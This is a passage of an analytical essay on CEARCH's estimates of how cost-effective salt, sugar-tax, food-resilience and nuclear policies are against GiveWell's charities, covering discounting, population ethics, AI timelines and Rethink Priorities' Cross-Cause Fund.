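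Tan read this as "about 5x existing GiveWell top charities". He is right on cost per death averted, because GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for USD 3,500 to USD 5,500, which is four to six times USD 855.

On GiveWell's own measure of value, the advantage nearly disappears. GiveWell's top charities mostly save young children, whereas heart disease usually kills people who are middle-aged or older. GiveWell counts a cardiovascular death as about a quarter of the death of a child under five, so USD 855 per death is equivalent to about USD 3,400 per child's life, roughly the same as the cheapest top charity. The 14x figure for salt also suggests that the advantage is smaller than fivefold. If salt were five times as good as the top charities, they would score only about 3x, but GiveWell's bar for making a grant in 2025 was 8x to 10x. Its grants that year averaged 16x, according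 to its review of 2025, although most of the money went to programmes other than the top charities.

Counting in DALYs does not justify the 5x figure either. The figure would be about right if each death counted as 29.3 DALYs, but CEARCH uses that number for a person of median age, and people who die of heart disease are usually older.

GiveWell's estimate is only a partial test of CEARCH's 30x, because the two cover different work. GiveWell's programme would pay for publicity and promote the salt substitute directly, and its effects would fade within a few years, whereas a law could last for decades. GiveWell also attributes 77% of its programme's benefit to the substitute and only 23% to eating less salt, the aim of the policies CEARCH recommends. In the Chinese trial, people took in 57% more potassium but only 8% less sodium. No trial has been designed to detect whether eating less salt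 prevents deaths, and GiveWell notes that experts disagree about whether it does. All the experts Tan interviewed, however, favoured prevention through policy. Tan knew of the substitute but preferred salt limits because the substitute costs more than ordinary salt. He still intended to have advocates suggest it to governments. GiveWell's findings are a good reason to give it more weight.

### Health and catastrophe in one table

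CEARCH lists health and catastrophic risks together in its table of results. These are some of the rows, with the multiples as CEARCH rounds them:

| Cause or intervention | DALYs per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple | Depth | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenal limitation | 3,341,695 | 5,000x | Shallow | No |
| Type 2 diabetes | 35,135 | 50x | Deep | Yes |
| Food supply after a catastrophe | 24,237 | 30x | Deep | Yes |
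| Hypertension | 23,168 | 30x | Deep | Yes |
| Coronary heart disease | 18,503 | 30x | Shallow | No |
| Noise at work | 15,997 | 30x | Shallow | No |
| Low physical activity | 12,065 | 10x | Intermediate | No |
| Protective equipment for pandemics | 2,162 | 3x | Shallow | No |
| Climate change (green aluminium) | 1,754 | 2x | Shallow | No |
| Asteroids | 1,352 | 2x | Shallow | No |
| Climate change (heat-tolerant crops) | 769 | 1x | Shallow | No |
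| Nuclear abolition | 248 | 0.4x | Shallow | No |
| Access to mental health drugs | 28 | 0.04x | Shallow | No |

The two categories' scores overlap. The health rows range from 0.04x to 50x, and the catastrophic-risk rows from 0.4x to 5,000x. The low scores for asteroids, pandemics and climate change all come from shallow reports, so other ways of reducing those risks might score much better, as happened with nuclear war.

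A high score may fall as CEARCH researches a cause more deeply. The three causes it recommends are the only ones with deep reports. Between the first and last rounds of research, the DALY figure fell about eightfold for hypertension and about eighteenfold for diabetes. If the figure for coronary heart disease fell by either factor, its score would drop below 4x.

Arsenal limitation would still rank first, at nearly 300x, if its estimate were cut eighteenfold, so ordinary shrinkage doesn't explain why CEARCH leaves it out. The problem is the average used to estimate its chance of success, and CEARCH dropped the cause before giving it a second round. A donor who chose from the table by score alone would put all their money into the cause with the least-supported estimate.

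Tan agrees with a commenter, Nick, that the estimates are too uncertain for ranking to be much use. He prefers a funding bar, as do most grantmakers he knows of. GiveWell likewise uses its models mainly to decide whether a programme is good enough to fund, rather than to rank those that are. With a bar of 10x, salt, sugar and food policy all pass, and a donor can choose among them on other grounds, such as the strength of the evidence or whether a good organisation needs the money. The 5,000x estimate also passes this bar, and only CEARCH's requirement of further research excludes it.

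### How much to believe the multiples

In May 2025, Grilo asked Tan how cost-effective CEARCH's own grants were. Tan said they were nominally 30 to 50 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. His cautious guess was 9 to 15 times, after a threefold cut to allow for GiveWell's stricter discounting. He based the cut on an internal comparison with GiveWell's methods and stressed that the result remained very uncertain.

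He does not apply this correction when comparing CEARCH with other organisations, which he thinks are no stricter. It also does not change the order of CEARCH's own causes, since it reduces all their estimates equally. It matters when choosing between these causes and a malaria charity, but the causes remain comfortably ahead after the correction. A general discount cannot, however, fix a problem in a particular model, such as how it treats government costs or lost freedom.

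### What donors have funded

The grants so far are small. CEARCH gave USD 150,000 to an organisation in the Philippines working on salt reduction and USD 63,000 to one in Ghana that helps enforce the country's existing tax on sugary drinks. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, provided much of the money for this work through a USD 100,000 budget. Tan and five other donors paid for the Ghana grant.

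Neither grant exactly matches what CEARCH modelled. Ghana already has its tax, so the grant there doesn't involve the hardest step, persuading a government to pass one, and the 50x estimate is a poor guide to how much good better enforcement does. The Philippine grant is closer to the model because it supports limits on salt in food. In his latest update, Tan reported progress there, with legislation pending. There will be no health benefit to measure until a law passes and manufacturers change their recipes.

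Tan said in 2025 that CEARCH had moved only about USD 100,000 a year to this kind of policy work, while it had helped a partner move ten times as much to mental health. He blamed the high risk of failure. If each campaign has a 9% chance of success, a donor who funds one will probably achieve nothing, and a donor who funds eleven still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing them all fail. CEARCH's budget is far too small to spread the risk this widely.

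Both grants went to health policy, even though CEARCH also recommends food policy for a nuclear or volcanic winter and scores it about the same as salt policy. Tan still named this food policy in 2025 as an option for a donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible. It is an even harder choice for a cautious donor, because even a successful campaign may lead to a government plan that is never needed.

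Larger funders could do much more. Tan has advised grantmakers considering grants of USD 2 million to USD 4 million for salt policy and sugary-drink taxes. He recommended Resolve to Save Lives, an international health organisation, for its salt work in South and Southeast Asia. By September 2025, GiveWell had given it USD 700,000 for similar work in China, more than three times the total of CEARCH's two grants. GiveWell has since lowered its bar, which was 6x as of May 2026, so a salt programme that it rates at 14x now passes easily. Small donors to Resolve to Save Lives cannot restrict their gifts to its salt work, so Tan suggests giving through CEARCH's fund instead.

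## The assumptions behind the ranking: future people, discounting and AI

CEARCH's figure of 29.3 DALYs per averted death does not count any children the survivor may later have, because Tan takes what he calls a person-affecting view. In CEARCH's arsenal report, he counts the welfare of people who are alive now or will be born whatever the donor does, but not that of people who would exist only because of the intervention. If a nuclear war in 2080 killed a young woman, he would count her death but not the loss of the children she would have had.

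On the total view, additional happy lives count as benefits too. Tan used expected birth and death rates and his own discount rates to estimate that averting one death preserves or creates 6.4 lives, which would make arsenal limitation about 6.4 times as cost-effective. He thought this would hardly affect the ranking, because a child saved from malaria also grows up and has children. That child may leave more descendants than somebody saved from a nuclear war a century from now, since birth rates are higher today.

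This is a good argument about malaria and nuclear war, but not about the health policies that CEARCH funds. Heart disease mostly kills people who have already had their children, so preventing it adds few descendants. If the total view added nothing to the value of salt policy or the tax on sugary drinks but raised the value of the malaria charities by the full factor of 6.4, salt policy would fall from 30x to about 5x, below CEARCH's bar, and the tax would fall from 50x to about 8x. Food policy would lose much less, because famine also kills children and young adults. A donor who holds the total view therefore has a reason to prefer food policy to salt policy, although CEARCH scores them about equally.

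### Do births recover after a catastrophe?

Tan's argument depends on births not rebounding after a catastrophe, so that the population stays permanently lower. If births did rebound, he wrote, saving people from a near-extinction event would be worth more than saving them in ordinary times, because humanity would soon make up for ordinary losses but could not recover from extinction. He called the question critical and said CEARCH intended to research it.

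Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test it with standard population models. They divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a disaster by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1, since both percentages are 100%. A disaster that kills half of humanity and leaves every later generation half as large also scores 1. The score is lower if the population recovers, and higher if later generations shrink by a larger percentage than the present one.

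The answer depends on why people have children:

- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as before, and a population that falls by half stays at half. This matches Tan's assumption.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population has recovered.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern birth rates, richer survivors can afford more children, but higher wages also make it costlier to take time off to raise them. With Alexandrie and Eden's inputs, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%, while larger losses grow. The score is highest for a loss of about 35%.

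The average nuclear war in Tan's analysis kills about 40% of humanity, which is close to that peak. But the peak applies to a disaster that leaves factories and cities standing. If a war destroyed people and capital in equal proportion, survivors' wages and wealth would stay the same, and the Barro-Becker model would give a score of 1. The famines Pinsent considers after mild cooling kill 3% or 6% of humanity and leave factories intact, so the model predicts a partial recovery, as it does for malaria deaths.

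Only the Malthusian model clearly predicts the rebound that would undermine Tan's argument, and it fits modern history badly, because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. Tan's assumption is therefore reasonable for the coming decades but less safe for the distant future. Alexandrie and Eden note that resource limits could return if families with many children come to make up most of the population, or if AI makes the economy grow until it runs short of land or energy. Alexandrie, summarising a later version of the work, adds that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if a disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people. Such a loss of resources seems unlikely after a nuclear winter, since most farmland would become usable again.

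### How discounts shorten the future

Tan's nuclear model reduces the value of later years by several annual rates:

| Reason for the discount | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| The treaty may collapse | 2% |
| People are older on average, so each has fewer healthy years to lose | 0.4% |
| A nuclear war may already have killed everyone | 0.06% |
| Unknown factors may end the benefit | 0.1% |
| The population shrinks (after 2100 only) | 0.76% |

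The first four rates add up to 2.56% a year. A benefit that shrinks by 2.56% a year is worth a total of 39 times its first year's value (1 ÷ 0.0256), even if it continues forever. By 2100, a year's benefit has shrunk to about 14% of its original size. From then on, Tan holds the median age constant and assumes a shrinking population, which raises the rate to 2.92%.

If the population stays constant until 2100, the years up to then are worth about 34 baseline years, and all the years after that are worth about five. Tan's published total is higher, at 52, partly because he uses United Nations projections in which the population grows at first.

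Without the risk of the treaty collapsing, the same calculation gives about 133 baseline years. But discounting has little effect on the order of CEARCH's causes, because the benefits of salt policy last for 44 baseline years and those of food policy for 25. If the benefits of all three causes lasted equally long, their relative scores would change by at most a factor of about two.

### A future in space

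Denkenberger, of ALLFED, objected that Tan's multiplier is as low as 6.4 only because Tan assumes that the risk of extinction never falls. Many people who study this risk expect it to fall dramatically if humanity survives the next few centuries and begins to settle the galaxy. Denkenberger assumed a 1% chance that people settle the galaxy and build Dyson spheres (structures that capture most of a star's energy) that last a billion years. He estimated about 10^33 expected future lives, and far more if digital minds count.

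Tan replied that he had tested falling discount rates and found that they made little difference. Most of the discounting happens in the early years, and the constant 0.1% for uncertainty outweighs whatever happens in the distant future.

He is right about a treaty. If the risk of extinction fell to zero, the combined discount rate would drop only from 2.56% to 2.50%, and a permanent stream of benefits would be worth 40 times its first year's value instead of 39. The treaty would still probably collapse within a century, so the number of people alive in the year 10,000 hardly affects its value.

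The reply fails if the benefit is humanity's survival and the population can grow enormously. Suppose that only 1% of Denkenberger's 10^33 lives are lived around stars that people settle within 10,000 years, and that these lives are spread evenly over a billion years. That is 10^22 lives a year. At 0.1% a year, an endless stream is worth 1,000 times its first year's value, and a delay of 10,000 years reduces it to 0.0045%:

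10^22 × 1,000 × 0.000045 = 4.5 × 10^20 lives

This is still more than 50 billion times the number of people alive today. The uncertainty discount looks decisive in Tan's model because he also assumes that the population shrinks after 2100.

A huge future does not by itself favour work on catastrophes. Alexandrie and Eden illustrate this with malaria nets. They add USD 40,000 of capital to the USD 5,000 cost of saving a life, so that the extra person does not reduce anybody's wages or wealth. If the larger population persists and about 10^24 people are still to live, USD 100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10^11 lives. That is over a thousand times the published estimate for biosecurity that they use for comparison. They present the calculation only as an illustration, because it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely.

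Tan's claim that the same multiplier applies to every cause would not hold in the future Denkenberger describes. That future is Malthusian, with the energy of the stars setting the size of the population, so saving a child from malaria today adds nothing to the number of people who eventually live there, while preventing extinction secures all of them.

Grilo argues in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* that a world which narrowly escapes extinction is probably only slightly better than one which does not, and that preventing extinction may barely change the chance of an astronomically good future. This is plausible, but a small chance is not enough to justify Tan's ranking. If one in a million worlds saved from extinction went on to settle the galaxy, the expected number of lives would still be enormous.

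CEARCH's person-affecting view avoids the problem because it excludes people who would exist only if humanity avoided extinction. A donor who rejects that view and thinks space settlement is possible should look for whatever most reduces the risk of extinction. None of the three causes that CEARCH recommends does that. Limiting nuclear arsenals might, since Tan assumes that a nuclear war has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but the chance of achieving such limits is unknown.

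### The missing row for AI

CEARCH's table of results has no row for AI risk, and CEARCH seems not to have published an estimate elsewhere. This is a large gap, because CEARCH set out to compare the movement's main causes. Other organisations also publish little on this. A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that large funders have no strong reason to share their analyses, since they will get money anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism. One exception is a published analysis that covers only people who make videos about AI safety.

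CEARCH's figures show how effective such work would have to be. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, a loss of 234 billion DALYs at 29.3 per death. To match food policy's 24,000 DALYs, spending USD 100,000 would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten million. At that rate, USD 1 billion would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

This counts only the deaths, and no future generations. A person-affecting view therefore does not rule out spending on AI risk, a point that *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes about extinction risks in general. Someone who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may easily believe that a billion dollars would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points, but for someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, the same reduction would mean removing the whole risk.

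Tan is closer to the second group. He told Grilo that CEARCH was generally more sceptical about AI, both about "paperclipping" (an AI destroying humanity while pursuing a trivial goal) and about extremely optimistic forecasts of economic growth. He had already left AI out of the extinction discount in the nuclear model, because forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are more precise than forecasts of whether it will kill people. Adding an AI risk of 1% a year to that model would reduce the value of a permanent benefit from 39 times its first year's value to 28, but this would not by itself reorder the causes.

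A sharp break in history would matter more. Grilo calculated that sugar-tax advocacy would keep 3.88% of its cost-effectiveness if a donor ignored everything after ten years, and 0.637% if the limit were five years. A score of 50x would fall to about 2x or 0.3x, if the malaria charities lost nothing. The charities would lose much less than the advocacy, because nets start to protect people soon after they receive them, whereas a government must first pass a tax and diabetes then takes years to develop.

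Grilo would not apply either limit himself. He expects the full automation of remote work to take decades, and he thinks health policy would still do some good afterwards. The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose view prompted the question, gave a median of 20 years for full automation. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in its 2026 *Frequently asked questions*, calls it plausible that AI will reach "a transformative level within the coming decade". A donor should therefore take the ten-year limit seriously, but as only one of several possibilities. If a donor gives it a one-in-four chance and otherwise accepts CEARCH's estimate, the tax still scores about 38x.

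Tan answered that fast economic growth weakens the case for raising incomes, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, but has much less effect on the case for improving health. He added that growth could even make prevention more valuable, since richer people consume more and suffer more from diabetes and similar diseases. His first point is sound, because lost income makes up only about 16% of the burden in his salt estimate and removing it would change little. His second point is weaker, because an economy growing at 10% a year, his example, would probably also produce better drugs and let more people afford them.

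Tan has also criticised how 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on AI risk, estimates its impact, which it does partly by multiplying each career change by the importance of the cause. Tan accepts the method in principle but thinks this multiplier is probably the largest source of uncertainty, because causes can differ in importance by many orders of magnitude. For someone who doubts human-level AI is coming, or fears that sending people into AI companies makes things worse, the result could be zero or strongly negative. An outside funder would also find the estimate hard to check.

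The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the chance of success in CEARCH's nuclear estimate. It is a reason for CEARCH to publish an AI estimate with a wide range, as it did for nuclear war.

### Dividing money between worldviews

A donor who cannot settle these questions can split the money among causes. In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight other funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including AI.

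At launch, its model scored each fund under 14 worldviews, each a set of answers about how much animals matter, how much the future counts and how much risk to accept. Five of them, which together had 30% of the total weight, ignored all effects after 100 years. The model generally follows Denkenberger's picture of the distant future, in which extinction risk is unusually high now and falls if humanity survives.

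The model then combined the worldviews using nine methods, such as simulated bargaining over each worldview's share of the budget. It allocated an assumed budget of USD 200 million in steps of USD 2 million, lowering each fund's score as the fund received more money.

About 46% went to animal welfare. A commenter, Chris Leong, questioned this because of the pace of AI progress. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, a figure he chose after informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90% barely changed the share for animals and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

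A uniform cut doesn't reflect Grilo's point that slow policies could lose more of their value than quick ones. Davis agreed that timing deserved better treatment, and the model has since changed. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a separate AI multiplier for each fund, which can exceed 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective. Users can also set separate weights for years of life saved and years lived by people born later. Donors can therefore choose between the person-affecting and total views, whereas CEARCH builds a single choice into every score.

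The fund's split still depends on the weights that its staff give to each worldview. Rethink Priorities writes on its *Cross-Cause Fund* page that it has least confidence in the division among catastrophic-risk funds. The model also scores whole funds, so it cannot be used to test CEARCH's estimates for salt or food policy. The fund paid out more than USD 700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

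CEARCH's unpublished comparisons with animal welfare include the harm to animals that people eat. Tan says this harm reduces the value of saving a human life but leaves it positive. He reviews the comparisons periodically, and worries that answering public comments on them would take too much time from CEARCH's other work.
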